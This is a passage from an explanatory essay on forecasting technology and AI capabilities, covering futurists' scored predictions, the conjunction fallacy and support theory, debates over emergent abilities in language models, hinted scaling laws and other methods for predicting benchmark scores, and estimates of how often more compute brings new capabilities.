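Someone who knew nothing about the items and gave each one a 50% chance would have scored 0.25. Kahn and Wiener had thought of dozens of innovations that did arrive, but their probabilities scored worse than that.

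Science-fiction writers are a natural test of imagination. In *The Track Record of Futurists Seems ... Fine*, Karnofsky describes asking the research group Arb Research to score Isaac Asimov, Arthur C. Clarke and Robert Heinlein. He chose them because they were famous for their stories, not for accurate forecasts. Arb collected about a third of their non-fiction, extracted the predictions that involved technology, and marked each as correct, incorrect or ambiguous. These are the results for predictions that looked at least 30 years ahead:

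| Writer | Correct | Incorrect | Ambiguous | Share correct, leaving out ambiguous | Share correct among difficult predictions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asimov | 23 | 29 | 14 | 44% | 10 of 21 (48%) |
| Clarke | 129 | 148 | 48 | 47% | 14 of 24 (58%) |
| Heinlein | 19 | 41 | 7 | 32% | 1 of 17 (6%) |

Asimov predicted in 1964 that by 2014 people would study documents and read books on their telephone screens, and that ground vehicles would increasingly travel a foot or two above the road. Leech (2022), in *Scoring the Big 3's predictive performance*, concludes that the three writers he scored were not great but "weren't terrible either". Counting ambiguous predictions as failures lowers their shares of correct predictions to 35%, 40% and 28%.

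Asimov and Clarke seem to have done slightly better on difficult predictions than on the rest. The samples are small, and the difficulty scale may explain part of the difference. Arb's top grade for difficulty was "prescient, no trend to go off", and a scorer who knows that a prediction came true is more likely to call it prescient. Scoring outcomes is also subjective. In *Automating Arb's Big Three Report*, Spicer had a language model score the predictions in one of Asimov's articles by Arb's rules. After Spicer adjusted the instructions to bring the scores closer together, the model agreed with Arb on seven of the ten predictions that both had identified.

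Scorers can disagree by much more than this. The entrepreneur Peter Diamandis credited Kurzweil with 86% accuracy on a list of predictions from Wikipedia. Luu scored the same list and got 7%. Luu also gave the physicist Michio Kaku 3% and the business author Patrick Dixon 10%, but gave the software engineer Steve Yegge 50%. Luu attributes Yegge's higher score to his deep knowledge of his subject, while most futurists applied one or two big ideas to everything. This is plausible, but the comparison is weak evidence for it, because Luu took the futurists from a list and picked the better forecasters from memory because they had decent records. A hit rate also means little without some measure of how difficult the predictions were. The economist Bryan Caplan scored 100%, mostly by betting against other people's rash predictions.

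### Does a steady hardware trend explain the results for computing?

Albright divided Kahn and Wiener's list into nine fields. About 80% of the forecasts in computers and communication were correct, a much higher share than in any other field. This may be because of Moore's law, which Gordon Moore had described in 1965, two years before the book came out. If the components on a chip kept getting cheaper, it was fairly safe to expect that more businesses would use computers and that communication would cost less, whereas no such trend supported the forecast of human hibernation.

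The 80% figure is consistent with this explanation but doesn't confirm it, because computing also differed from the other fields in other ways. Businesses could buy computers one at a time, while a missile defence, another of the lowest-rated forecasts, needed a government to pay for a whole system. Large companies were already using computers in 1967, so some of the computing forecasts may have been easier. A better test would compare equally difficult forecasts from fields with and without steady trends.

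Even when a trend is steady, forecasters cannot tell from it what people will do with the technology. Kurzweil and Kaku both relied on continued growth in computing power, and Luu gave both very low scores. Dixon correctly saw that telephone lines were getting cheaper, but he misjudged what households would want and predicted that by 2005 homes would have a large number of them.

Kurzweil also expected exponential growth where the data did not show it. In 2001 he wrote that human life expectancy was rising by almost half a year per year, and that within ten years it would be rising by more than a year per year. According to Luu's figures, it was then rising by about 0.3 years per year worldwide and 0.2 in the United States, and the long-run trend was roughly linear or slowing.

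Forecasts of what AI will do with more compute resemble Dixon's forecast about telephone lines, unless somebody has measured how performance on the particular task changes with compute.

### Amara's law

Roy Amara, a president of the Institute for the Future, said in 1978 that people tend to overestimate a technology's effect in the short run and underestimate it in the long run. If Amara's law holds for AI, it supports Erdil's view that forecasts for more than a few years ahead are too cautious.

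The law is hard to test because it gives no length for the short or long run and no measure of a technology's effect. People also tend to illustrate it with technologies that succeeded, such as the internet, and many of those were once underestimated. Nuclear mining failed, and nobody had underestimated its long-run effect.

Some of the scored forecasts are evidence against Amara's law. Karnofsky reports that about as many of Kurzweil's 1999 predictions for 2009 were true as false. Among his predictions for 2019, false ones outnumbered true ones by almost three to one, and Karnofsky judges his predictions too aggressive overall. Kahn and Wiener's forecasts, which looked 33 years ahead, were also too optimistic. These forecasters are enthusiasts, so they may not represent the "people" Amara had in mind, and a defender of the law can always say that 33 years is still the short run. To test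 the law properly, researchers would have to choose a set of technologies before anyone knew which would succeed, and collect forecasts for each at two fixed dates.

### How detail raises probabilities

A more specific event can never be more probable than a general one that includes it. If A and B are two events, the probability of both is at most the probability of B alone:

P(A and B) ≤ P(B)

Tversky and Kahneman (1983), in *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning*, found that people often judge a specific event to be more likely than a broader event that includes it, an error they named the conjunction fallacy. In April 1982 they asked 245 students in British Columbia about events in the following year. Half estimated the probability of a flood somewhere in North America that would drown more than 1,000 people. The other half estimated the probability of an earthquake in California that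 would cause such a flood. The average estimate was 2.2% for any such flood and 3.1% for one caused by a California earthquake.

Professional forecasters made the same mistake. At a forecasting congress in Istanbul that July, Tversky and Kahneman questioned 115 participants, many of whom had used scenarios in their work. One group gave an average probability of 0.14% to a complete suspension of diplomatic relations between the United States and the Soviet Union in 1983. Another group gave 0.47% to a Russian invasion of Poland together with such a suspension. The second estimate was more than three times the first, although adding a cause made the event narrower.

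A reasonable objection to these two experiments is that the scenario may have corrected a failure of imagination. The people who read about Poland may have realised that an invasion could plausibly lead to a diplomatic break, which the other group had overlooked. If so, the other group's estimate was too low. The two groups' answers are inconsistent, but this alone does not show which group was nearer the truth.

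Another of Tversky and Kahneman's experiments answers part of the objection, because every participant saw both descriptions. They told 115 students about a man picked at random from a health survey and asked which was more probable: that he had had a heart attack, or that he had had a heart attack and was over 55. More than half, 58%, wrongly chose the second. When the question paired one man's heart attack with an unrelated man's age, only 29% made the corresponding mistake. Tversky and Kahneman concluded that the link between age and heart attacks made the combination seem more likely.

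The wording of the question also matters. Gigerenzer (1991) argues that most of these supposed errors do not violate probability theory. He also holds that many of them disappear when people are asked about frequencies, according to Collins in *Gigerenzer versus Kahneman and Tversky*. Tversky and Kahneman's results partly support this second claim. When they asked what percentage of men belonged to a group and to a narrower group within it, 65% of the students gave a higher figure for the narrower group. When they asked how many of 100 men belonged to each, the share fell to 25%, and to 11% among students who also estimated how many of the men were over 55. A technology forecaster can use the same method by asking how many of 100 technologies at a similar stage reached the market within ten years.

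Detailed scenarios can also mislead because people tend to overestimate the chance that a series of likely steps will all succeed. Suppose a household robot needs seven advances, each with a 90% chance of arriving by 2035 if the earlier ones do. The chance of all seven arriving by then is 0.9⁷, or about 48%. A story about the robot's success follows a single path, but the robot could fail in many ways, each of them unlikely.

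### When the parts add up to more than the whole

Tversky and Koehler, in *Support Theory* (1994), offered a general explanation of such errors. In their theory, people attach probabilities to descriptions of events and not to the events themselves. Each description A has some amount of support, s(A), which is the strength of the evidence that comes to mind for it. The probability that a person gives to A over an alternative B is:

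P(A, B) = s(A) / (s(A) + s(B))

People find less support for a broad description, such as "some other subject", than for its parts considered one by one. Listing those parts raises both the support people find for the description and the probability they give it.

Koehler, Brenner and Tversky (1997), in *The Enhancement Effect in Probability Judgment*, tested this on 115 students and staff at Stanford. They described imaginary students, each with exactly one major: economics, political science, psychology or sociology. For each imaginary student, participants read about one course the student had taken and estimated the probability of one major. The probabilities for the four majors should add up to 100%, but for 108 of the 115 participants they added up to more.

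A simple case shows how this happens. Suppose the evidence supports all four majors equally, with a support of 1 each. A participant who considers economics has to compare it with "not economics", which covers the other three. If the participant gives those three only half the support they would have one by one, "not economics" has a support of 1.5 instead of 3:

P(economics) = 1 / (1 + 1.5) = 40%

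The same calculation gives 40% for each of the other majors. The four parts therefore add up to 160%, though the probability that the student has one of the four majors is 100%.

Koehler and colleagues also found that the total rose when the evidence fitted all the possibilities well. It was higher for students who had taken statistics, a typical course for all four majors, than for those who had taken physics. Similarly, a striking new AI model may seem to support several rival predictions about which industry AI will transform first, and a forecaster may raise the probability of each without lowering the others. Koehler and colleagues cite earlier studies in which experts, namely physicians and options traders, also gave probabilities that added up to more than 100%.

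### Where imagination is useful

Imagination can still help forecasters despite these results. Tversky and Kahneman wrote that scenarios are useful for stimulating the imagination and for showing that an outcome is feasible, but warned against using them as the main way of assigning probabilities. Koehler and colleagues also note that unpacking a broad description may remind people of possibilities they had overlooked. For example, a forecaster who thinks of household robots for the first time would be right to raise the probability of large changes in housework.

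It therefore makes sense to use imagination to list possible outcomes, and to use base rates (how often similar things have happened before) and evidence to set their probabilities. Imagination alone cannot distinguish likely outcomes from unlikely ones. The blog post *Welcome to the Future* reproduces Clarke's list of long-expected inventions, which includes submarines, telephones and spaceships, but also teleportation, telepathy and communication with the dead.

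The lists by Kahn and Wiener, Asimov, Clarke and Heinlein suggest that between a third and a half of specific technology forecasts over 30 years or more come true. This base rate covers only predictions that a well-informed person thought worth publishing, and the rate for everything people can imagine must be much lower. The base rate is also only a starting point, because evidence about the particular technology matters too. Newcomb in effect used a base rate when he argued that inventions people had sought for centuries seldom arrived, but he gave too little weight to what experimenters had already learned about wings and engines. For an AI capability, similar evidence might be a prototype that works some of the time, or a measured link between compute and performance on the task.

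Forecasters who imagine several capabilities also have to consider how they are related. Suppose someone gives a 20% chance each to AI that can do housework, nursing and building work by 2035. The three are not mutually exclusive, so their probabilities do not have to add up to less than 100%. If they are independent, the chance that at least one arrives is:

1 − 0.8³ = 49%

But all three depend on robots that can handle objects reliably. If that is the only obstacle, either all three will arrive or none will, so the chance of at least one is still 20%. Thinking of a fourth job for the same robots would not raise that chance.

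Finally, a forecaster should reserve some probability for capabilities that nobody has thought of, as Comte should have done for an unknown way of studying the stars. Hit rates cannot show how much probability to reserve, because they cover only the predictions that people made. Researchers could estimate this by counting how many of the most important inventions by 2000 were missing from Kahn and Wiener's list.

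## Can a capability be predicted before any model has it?

A developer can forecast a large language model's loss accurately before training it, but often cannot tell which tasks the finished model will be able to do. Ganguli, Hernandez and colleagues (2022), in *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models*, compare this with forecasting the weather, where seasonal averages are easier to predict than the weather on a particular day. Loss is an average over a huge range of text, and any one task makes up a tiny part of it, so performance on that task can change quickly while the average falls smoothly.

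Their clearest example is three-digit addition. Versions of GPT-3 with fewer than 6 billion parameters got less than 1% of the sums right. A version with 13 billion parameters got 8%, and the full model, with 175 billion, got 80%. Someone who had tested only the small versions would have seen almost no trend to extrapolate from.

Another example is weaker evidence of a sudden jump. DeepMind's model Gopher scored 60% on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects, while versions with fewer than 6 billion parameters scored under 30%, not much better than the 25% expected from guessing. But the full Gopher had 280 billion parameters, nearly 50 times as many, so these scores don't show whether performance jumped or rose gradually between those sizes.

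### Emergent capabilities

Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, collected dozens of such emergent abilities, which larger models have and smaller ones lack. They conclude that nobody could have predicted these abilities just by extrapolating from the smaller models. For each ability, they list the training compute at which it first appeared:

| Ability | Model | Training compute (FLOP) |
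|---|---|---|
| Eight-digit addition, after extra training to write out the steps | LaMDA | 8.9 × 10¹⁹ |
| Three-digit addition, from examples in the prompt | GPT-3 | 2.3 × 10²² |
| Mathematical word problems, with the reasoning written out | LaMDA | 1.3 × 10²³ |
| Four- and five-digit addition, from examples in the prompt | GPT-3 | 3.1 × 10²³ |
| Word in Context, a test of word meaning | PaLM | 2.5 × 10²⁴ |

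These thresholds depend on the method as well as the task. Training models to write out the steps began to help with eight-digit sums at about 1/260 of the compute that GPT-3 needed for three-digit sums without that training. Wei and colleagues warn that the scale at which an ability appears is not fixed and that better data could lower it.

The Word in Context benchmark is an example of how a model's failure can mislead forecasters. GPT-3 did no better than chance on it when given a single example. Its developers suspected that the model's design or training objective was the cause, and suggested training a different kind of model of similar size. Google's PaLM later beat chance with about eight times as much compute and without the suggested redesign.

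### How a scoring rule can create a jump

In 2023, Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, argued that many of these jumps came from the way researchers had scored the answers. A language model writes in tokens, which are words or parts of words. Suppose that a correct answer is n tokens long, that the model gets each token right with probability p, and that its errors are independent. If a researcher gives credit only when the whole answer is right, the expected score is:

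score = pⁿ

For a ten-token answer, steady improvement on single tokens produces these scores:

| Accuracy per token | Tokens right out of ten, on average | Answers wholly right |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 5 | 0.1% |
| 0.60 | 6 | 0.6% |
| 0.70 | 7 | 3% |
| 0.80 | 8 | 11% |
| 0.90 | 9 | 35% |
| 0.95 | 9.5 | 60% |

The middle column rises steadily, but the last one stays near zero and then climbs steeply. A small test makes the jump look even sharper. A model that gets 0.6% of answers right has about a 55% chance of scoring zero on 100 questions, so a researcher might report that it lacks the ability.

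Schaeffer and colleagues tested this explanation on GPT-3's arithmetic. Scores improved smoothly with model size when they counted the wrong tokens in each answer. Even under the strict rule, the smallest models did better than chance once they were tested on many more questions. On BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tasks, over 92% of the cases that other researchers had labelled emergent involved one of two all-or-nothing rules: an exact match with the right answer, or a point for ranking the right option first. Schaeffer and colleagues also produced "emergent" abilities in image-recognition networks by giving credit only when a network classified several images correctly in a row.

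They did not claim that emergence never happens. In their words, "some previously claimed emergent abilities appear to be mirages".

### What the reply leaves standing

People who use AI usually need the whole answer to be correct. An accounts department cannot pay an invoice with one wrong digit in ten, so the all-or-nothing score is the right one for that task. A smooth rise in accuracy per token can therefore produce a real and fairly sudden change in what a model is useful for.

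The change comes later for longer tasks. At 95% accuracy per token, the formula gives a 60% chance of getting ten tokens right but only a 0.6% chance of getting 100 right. A model needs 99.3% accuracy per token to have an even chance of getting all 100 right. These figures are only illustrative, because real errors are not independent and a model that checks its work can recover from a mistake. But they show why a system that looks competent over a few steps may almost never finish a long task.

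The reply also helps forecasters less than it first seems to, because to predict a larger model's score they would have to know its accuracy per token on that particular task. Wei and colleagues had already found, on six BIG-Bench tasks, that loss on the correct answers improved in small models even while their scores stayed near chance. This improvement did not let them predict the scale at which the scores would rise.

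The choice of metric does not explain every jump either. In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024) trained more than 30 models of different sizes on the same mixture of English and Chinese text. On eight of twelve benchmarks, scores improved from the start as loss fell. On the other four, all exams or mathematical word problems, models of every size performed at chance until their loss fell to about 2.2, then began to improve. The threshold was the same for a small model trained for a long time as for a larger one trained more briefly.

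To answer Schaeffer and colleagues, Du and colleagues scored the two exams again by the probability that a model gave to the correct option, which has no built-in threshold, and the turning point remained. Under a third metric, the Brier score, models improved somewhat before the turning point. But they point out that this score can improve without the model getting better at the task, for instance if a model that is guessing becomes less confident in its wrong answers.

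*Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, lists modular arithmetic and French–English translation among the tasks for which the choice of metric does not fully explain emergence. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a review from November 2026, concludes that the choice of metric explains some reported cases but not all, because researchers have also seen sharp transitions in continuous metrics and inside models during training.

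Chance also affects whether and when a model learns an ability. Researchers start each training run from random values, which they set with a number called a seed. *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (2026) compares ten models of each size, each trained with a different seed. Some of the smallest models learned a simple task of repeating a pattern and others never did, while all ten succeeded at both 160 million and 410 million parameters. Models of the same size also learned the task at different points in training. A developer who trains only one model of each size can therefore mistake a gradual rise in the chance of learning something for a sudden jump in ability.

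Signs inside a model may give its developer some warning of a new capability. *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast* (2026) uses an early internal sign to predict when a training run will form induction heads, parts of a network that find an earlier occurrence of the current text and copy what came next. The method gave no false alarms in 18 runs the researchers had set up so that the ability could not appear. However, it forecast only one simple mechanism, during a run, and the researchers knew what to look for.

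Some of the dispute is about the word "emergence". Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell (2025), in *Large Language Models and Emergence*, would reserve it for systems that reorganise so that a new and simpler description can predict their behaviour, as fluid dynamics describes water without following each molecule. By that standard, a jump on a benchmark is neither necessary nor sufficient for emergence. Havlík (2025), in *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?*, holds that neural networks do have genuinely emergent properties and that people arguing over metrics miss this. Forecasters can leave the question open, because on either view a capability could arrive when predicted or by surprise.

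### How often do scores follow a simple curve?

A downstream scaling law is a formula that links a model's loss or compute to its score on a particular task. Forecasters can check how often a simple formula of this kind fits without knowing what causes jumps. In *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025) examined 46 tasks from an earlier study that had reported predictable scaling. They found smooth, predictable improvement on 18 of them, or 39%. On the others, scores rose and then fell, got worse throughout, varied too much to show a clear curve, showed no trend, or stayed flat before a sudden rise.

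Details of the experiment could also change the result. Scores on CommonsenseQA, a test of everyday knowledge, rose and fell with scale in one research group's experiments but followed a clean curve in another's. The groups used different model designs, question formats and numbers of answer choices. On another task, the ranking of two sets of training data reversed when Lourie and colleagues measured loss on computer code instead of web text.

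The 39% figure is the share of tasks that fitted one family of curves. Models may have improved on the other 61% too, for example through a sudden rise that did not fit those curves. Lourie and colleagues drew on only two research projects, and they say better methods may overcome the difficulties.

Forecasts can be quite accurate when small models already do clearly better than chance. *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training* (2025) fits curves directly to benchmark scores and predicts the scores of models with up to 6.7 times as much compute, with an average error under 3 percentage points. But it fits the curves only to models that scored at least 5 points above chance, so this method cannot predict a capability that no small model has begun to show.

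Larger models do worse on some tasks, a pattern known as inverse scaling. *Brevity Constraints Reverse Performance Hierarchies in Language Models* (2026) reports it on between 3.9% and 11.3% of the problems in the benchmarks it examines, 115 problems in all. Small models averaged 66.1% on those problems and large ones 41.5%. This gap is hard to interpret because the researchers chose the problems on which large models did worse. The shares are more informative, and they suggest inverse scaling is a real but minor exception.

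Some inverse scaling also disappears when people prompt the models differently. *On the Limits of Scale* (2026) examines 375 cases in which a smaller model beat a larger one at answering questions about images. When the researchers had both models reason step by step, the smaller model kept a clear lead in 96 cases, but the larger model did better in 101. A forecast of a model's capabilities therefore has to specify how people will prompt it.

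### Giving small models part of the solution

Extrapolation is hardest when every existing model scores close to zero, which is the case Erdil emphasises. In November 2026, van Adrichem, Bailey and colleagues proposed a way round this in *Hinted Scaling Laws*. They give the model a hint to make each problem easier, measure how scores change with both the hint and the compute, and then calculate what a larger model would score with no hint.

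They vary the hint in three ways. In truncation, the model reads the first part of a worked solution. In masking, it reads the whole solution with some of the words hidden. The third method, logit mixing, uses a stronger model as a teacher. Before choosing each token, a language model gives every possible token a score, called a logit. The researchers add the teacher's scores to those of the small model, multiplied by the hint level H:

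mixed score = small model's score + H × teacher's score

At H = 0 the small model works alone, and as H increases the teacher has more influence over the answer.

They then fit a single formula, or joint law, to all the results. Here C is the logarithm (base 10) of training compute, and S is the share of problems solved:

S(C, H) = max(F, B + (A − B) × σ(β₁C + β₂H + β₃))

The function σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) is an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1. A and B are the curve's upper and lower limits, and F is a floor for models that have not yet begun to succeed. The number β₁ measures how much compute helps, β₂ measures how much hints help, and β₃ shifts the whole curve. Dividing β₂ by β₁ gives an exchange rate, the number of orders of magnitude of compute that have the same effect as one unit of hint.

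An invented example shows why this helps. Let A = 1, B = F = 0, β₁ = 1, β₂ = 4 and β₃ = −24. The formula then gives these scores:

| Training compute (FLOP) | No hint | H = 0.5 | H = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10¹⁸ | 0.2% | 2% | 12% |
| 10¹⁹ | 0.7% | 5% | 27% |
| 10²⁰ | 2% | 12% | 50% |
| 10²³ | 27% | 73% | 95% |

Without hints, the three small models all score 2% or less, and random error on a test of modest size could hide the differences between them. With hints, the differences are large enough to measure. The columns show the effect of compute and the rows show the effect of hints. In this example, half a unit of hint raises the score as much as 100 times more compute. A forecaster who has fitted the formula to the first three rows can set H to 0 and C to 23 to predict a score of 27%.

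The real experiment used Delphi, a series of openly available models trained the same way with between 3 × 10¹⁸ and 10²³ FLOP. Without hints, every Delphi model below 10²² FLOP solved only about 0.5% to 2% of the school mathematics problems in the GSM8K benchmark. Van Adrichem and colleagues used logit mixing with models of at most 10²⁰ FLOP to forecast the 10²³ FLOP model's score, and came within 3 percentage points of the true figure, 25.9%. An ordinary scaling law fitted to the same models gave a forecast 13 points too low, and adding models of up to 10²² FLOP only reduced the error to 12 points.

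This forecast covered a thousandfold increase in compute, which is how much Erdil expects the total compute used for AI to grow by the end of the decade. When the researchers started from even smaller models, with less than 1/3,000 of the largest model's compute, their forecast was off by 6.6 points. These results are the best evidence so far that scores near zero can hide a usable trend. When a model fails almost every problem, a forecaster can still learn something by finding out how much help it needs to succeed.

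Across Delphi and several families of finished models, with two harder benchmarks added, hinting reduced the median error from 21 percentage points to 4.3. Part of this improvement reflects how poorly ordinary curves predict when they are fitted to very few data points. An ordinary curve through two small models from the Qwen2.5 family predicted that the largest would solve nearly 100% of the problems in a mathematics competition. The largest model actually solved 12%, and the hinted forecast was off by 3 points.

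The method may not extend to capabilities that no model has. Van Adrichem and colleagues made their forecasts for models that already existed, on benchmarks that other models could already do to some extent. The largest Delphi model used about a third of GPT-3's training compute, and less than a nine-thousandth of GPT-6 Astra's. The teacher for the GSM8K forecast was a separate model that could read the full solution. The forecasts were poor when the researchers instead took teachers from the model families they were forecasting, as someone at the frontier might have to.

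Truncation and masking don't need a teacher, but on Delphi, one gave forecasts that were much too high and the other much too low when compute increased more than tenfold. Averaging the two worked well, partly because their errors cancelled out, which may not happen on a new task. Chance differences between training runs also affect the forecasts. Logit mixing had an average error of 3.3 points when the researchers used several seeds at most levels of compute, and 10.2 points when they used only the original seed at each level.

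The main comparisons also leave out families in which every model scored zero without hints, because predicting another zero would be trivial. But a test limited to families that eventually succeeded can't show forecasters how often the method gives false alarms, predicting capabilities that then fail to arrive.

### Other ways to find a signal

Van Adrichem and colleagues change the problem until a weak model can solve it. Patel, Reddy and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics*, instead leave the problem unchanged and measure how well a model predicts an expert's solution. They run the model over the solution and record the probability the model gave each token. If the expert's next step is to divide by three, for example, they can check whether "three" was among the model's five most likely choices. A model may do well on this measure long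 before it can solve a problem by itself.

They built 80 such measures, called proxy metrics, by averaging different statistics and giving more weight to some tokens than others. On six difficult benchmarks, a combination of these measures ranked 18 models with an average correlation of 0.81 with the true ranking, where 1 is a perfect match. The correlation for loss on ordinary web text was 0.36. The "experts" in this test were three other AI models, and their solutions did not all have to be correct.

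Patel and colleagues also used early training results to forecast scores later in the same run, across an 18-fold increase in compute. The typical error was 2.4 percentage points, less than half the error of forecasts based on loss or compute. But they tested only one model, with 7 billion parameters, on ten fairly easy benchmarks, and the proxy metrics gave the best forecast on only five of the ten. They have not shown that the method can forecast scores on hard reasoning tasks.

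In Patel and colleagues' ranking test, loss correlated weakly with ability, which seems to conflict with what Du and colleagues found. The training data probably explains the difference. Du and colleagues kept the data the same, while Patel and colleagues compared models from six families whose developers had used different data and methods of further training. *Small-Scale Experiments* (Lourie, Cho and colleagues, 2026) relies on earlier work showing that models with the same loss have the same capabilities if they learned from the same data, even when their size and design differ.

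This suggests a forecast in two steps, from compute to loss and then from loss to capability. *Small-Scale Experiments* reduces the compute needed for the first step. It finds scaling laws for loss in models with as few as 4 million parameters, if researchers search thoroughly for good training settings. The researchers saw no law when they tried 4 or 16 combinations of settings at each size, and got an accurate one only when they tried 256. Small errors still build up when they extrapolate to much larger models.

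The second step, predicting capability from loss, is harder for a new capability. If two models have the same loss, a developer who knows what one can do also knows roughly what the other can do. But this comparison can't show what a model would do at a loss that no model has yet reached. In the experiments by Du and colleagues, a researcher whose models had all stopped at a loss of 2.3 would have seen only chance scores on the four hard benchmarks, and the loss curve would not have shown that a threshold was close.

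All these methods work best when developers keep making models the same way. After a model has learned to predict text, developers usually train it further, for example to follow instructions or to reason. In *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026) used thousands of models to estimate how high scores can go after this further training, for a given amount of initial training compute. The limit, which they call a capability boundary, is the score that 98% of models with that much compute do not exceed. At 10²⁴ FLOP, it is 83% on a test of following instructions and 54% on hard mathematics problems.

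Zhang and colleagues then checked whether boundaries fitted to older models still held for newer ones. On four of six benchmarks, the share of newer models below the boundary stayed within two percentage points of the intended 98%. In mathematics the boundary kept rising because developers had learned to get more from the same initial compute. A forecaster who relied on compute alone would therefore have set the limit too low where methods were improving fastest. The study compared old and new models only at overlapping levels of compute, so its results show how well boundaries hold over time, but not whether they extend to larger models.

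Researchers can also train a neural network to do the forecasting. Hu, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Neural Neural Scaling Laws*, trained one on the records of 144 training runs. Given the first fifth of a new run, it predicted scores on 66 tasks over the rest of the run with an average error of 2.0 percentage points, compared with 3.6 for a standard curve. It also did well on tasks left out of its training. However, it needs early scores on each task, so it can forecast how a score will change but cannot identify a new ability.

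The methods compare as follows. Their errors come from different models and benchmarks, so the last column is not a ranking.

| Method | What a forecaster needs | Largest increase in compute tested | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct curve | Small models at least 5 points above chance | 6.7-fold | Average error under 3 points |
| Hinted scaling law | Worked solutions and several related models | Over 3,000-fold | With a teacher model, within 7 points on GSM8K, and within 3 points for a 1,000-fold increase; median error of 4.3 points overall |
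| Proxy metrics | Expert solutions and early stages of a run | 18-fold | Typical error of 2.4 points |
| Capability boundary | Scores of many existing models | None | Stable over time on four of six benchmarks |
| Trained forecaster | Scores and token probabilities from the first fifth of a run | 5-fold | Average error of 2.0 points |

### Tasks that nobody has written down

Every method in the table starts with a task that somebody has already thought of and knows how to score. This is enough for many important forecasts. A developer that wants to know whether its next model can solve a particular class of problem can write the problems, prepare solutions and test smaller models. Such forecasts could have reduced surprise at capabilities that people knew about but expected later.

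Developers cannot forecast abilities that nobody thinks to test. Ganguli and colleagues argue that large language models can be given such varied requests that whole areas of competence may stay unknown until someone happens to ask for them. In one experiment, they used language models to recommend products, a job usually done by specialised systems. The models got better at it as they grew, with very little task-specific training data. A developer could have forecast this improvement, but only after deciding to measure recommendations.

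Knowing the task may not be enough to predict the capability either. Hints and proxy metrics require worked solutions, and an open problem in mathematics has none. A forecaster would have to use solved problems that seem similar, and might misjudge how similar they are. Other tasks have no agreed measure of success. Two investors might disagree for years about whether an AI system had managed a company well, and a researcher would struggle to turn their opinions into a benchmark.

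Long tasks raise the cost as well. Van Adrichem and colleagues estimate that a single attempt by a leading model at one test of hacking ability costs $3,000 to $5,000, and a forecaster needs many attempts. They suggest extending hints to such tasks by replaying part of a successful attempt and letting the model finish from there. This requires a successful attempt to replay, so a forecaster could use it for work that people already do, but not for something that no person or machine has done.

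## How regularly has more compute brought new capabilities?

Forecasters who cannot name or test a future capability can still count how often new capabilities have appeared. Tamay Besiroglu, who founded Mechanize with Erdil and Matthew Barnett, did this in April 2025 on the podcast of Dwarkesh Patel, an investor in the company. He counted unlocks, meaning broad classes of tasks that AI once failed at but can now do well enough to be useful.

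### Three unlocks in nine orders of magnitude

Besiroglu estimated that training compute had grown by nine or ten orders of magnitude since AlexNet, the image-recognition network of 2012, and that this growth had brought about three capability unlocks. AI learned to play complex games such as Go and Dota between 2015 and 2020, then to use language well, and then to reason, write code and do mathematics. This works out to roughly one unlock for every three orders of magnitude, or one every three years. He thought compute could grow by perhaps three or four more orders of magnitude before data centres, power supplies and chip factories took up a sizeable share of world output.

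Besiroglu meant this as a rough guide, but it is easy to turn into a statistical model. Suppose unlocks arrive independently of one another, at an average rate of one per three orders of magnitude. The number that arrive then follows a Poisson distribution, the standard one for counts of independent events. If the expected number is m, the chance of exactly k unlocks is:

P(k) = mᵏ × e^(−m) / k!

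The expected number of unlocks, m, is 1.0 over three orders of magnitude of compute and 1.3 over four. The chance of at least one unlock is 1 − e^(−m), or 63% for three orders and 74% for four. The chance of three or more is 8% and 15%, respectively.

Besiroglu named three abilities that AI might still need to match people at remote work: coherence over very long tasks, agency (pursuing a goal by taking actions on its own), and full multimodal understanding (handling text, images and sound together as people do). If each counts as one unlock, AI will probably gain at least one of them before compute growth runs out, but probably not all three.

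### What three events can show

A rate estimated from three events is very uncertain. The usual 95% confidence interval for a Poisson count of three runs from 0.6 to 8.8. Over nine orders of magnitude, that is between one unlock per 15 orders and about one per order. The chance of at least one unlock in the next three orders could then be anywhere from 19% to 95%, and the chance of three or more anywhere from 0.1% to 56%.

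The result also depends on what counts as one unlock:

| What counts as an unlock since AlexNet | Number | Expected in the next three orders | Chance of at least one | Chance of three or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Games; language, including reasoning | 2 | 0.7 | 49% | 3% |
| Games; language; reasoning with code and mathematics | 3 | 1.0 | 63% | 8% |
| Image recognition; games; language; image generation; code; mathematics | 6 | 2.0 | 86% | 32% |

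Dividing past progress into more capabilities doesn't bring AI any closer to doing all remote work, although the longest list looks the most hopeful. Someone who divides past progress finely should divide the missing abilities in the same way. Agency, for example, might become planning, recovering from mistakes and learning unfamiliar software. If both lists become twice as long, we should expect twice as many new capabilities from more compute, but AI will also need twice as many.

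It matters more whether new capabilities arrive at a steady rate per year or per order of magnitude of compute. If AI lacks three capabilities and gains one every three years, it will have them all in about nine years. If each one instead takes three orders of magnitude more compute, AI will need nine more orders of magnitude in total, and Besiroglu thinks only three or four are available.

### What has arrived since April 2025

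Coherence over long tasks has improved the most clearly. The evaluation group METR measures the length of tasks AI can complete by how long they take a person. On the podcast, Patel said this length was doubling every seven months. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that METR found Claude Mythos Preview could work for "at least" 16 hours, which was near the limit of what METR's tasks could measure. Erdil had already objected that such tasks must be compact and have clear scoring, unlike the vague instructions and large codebases that researchers deal with. The result is therefore good evidence about well-defined software work but weaker evidence about other jobs.

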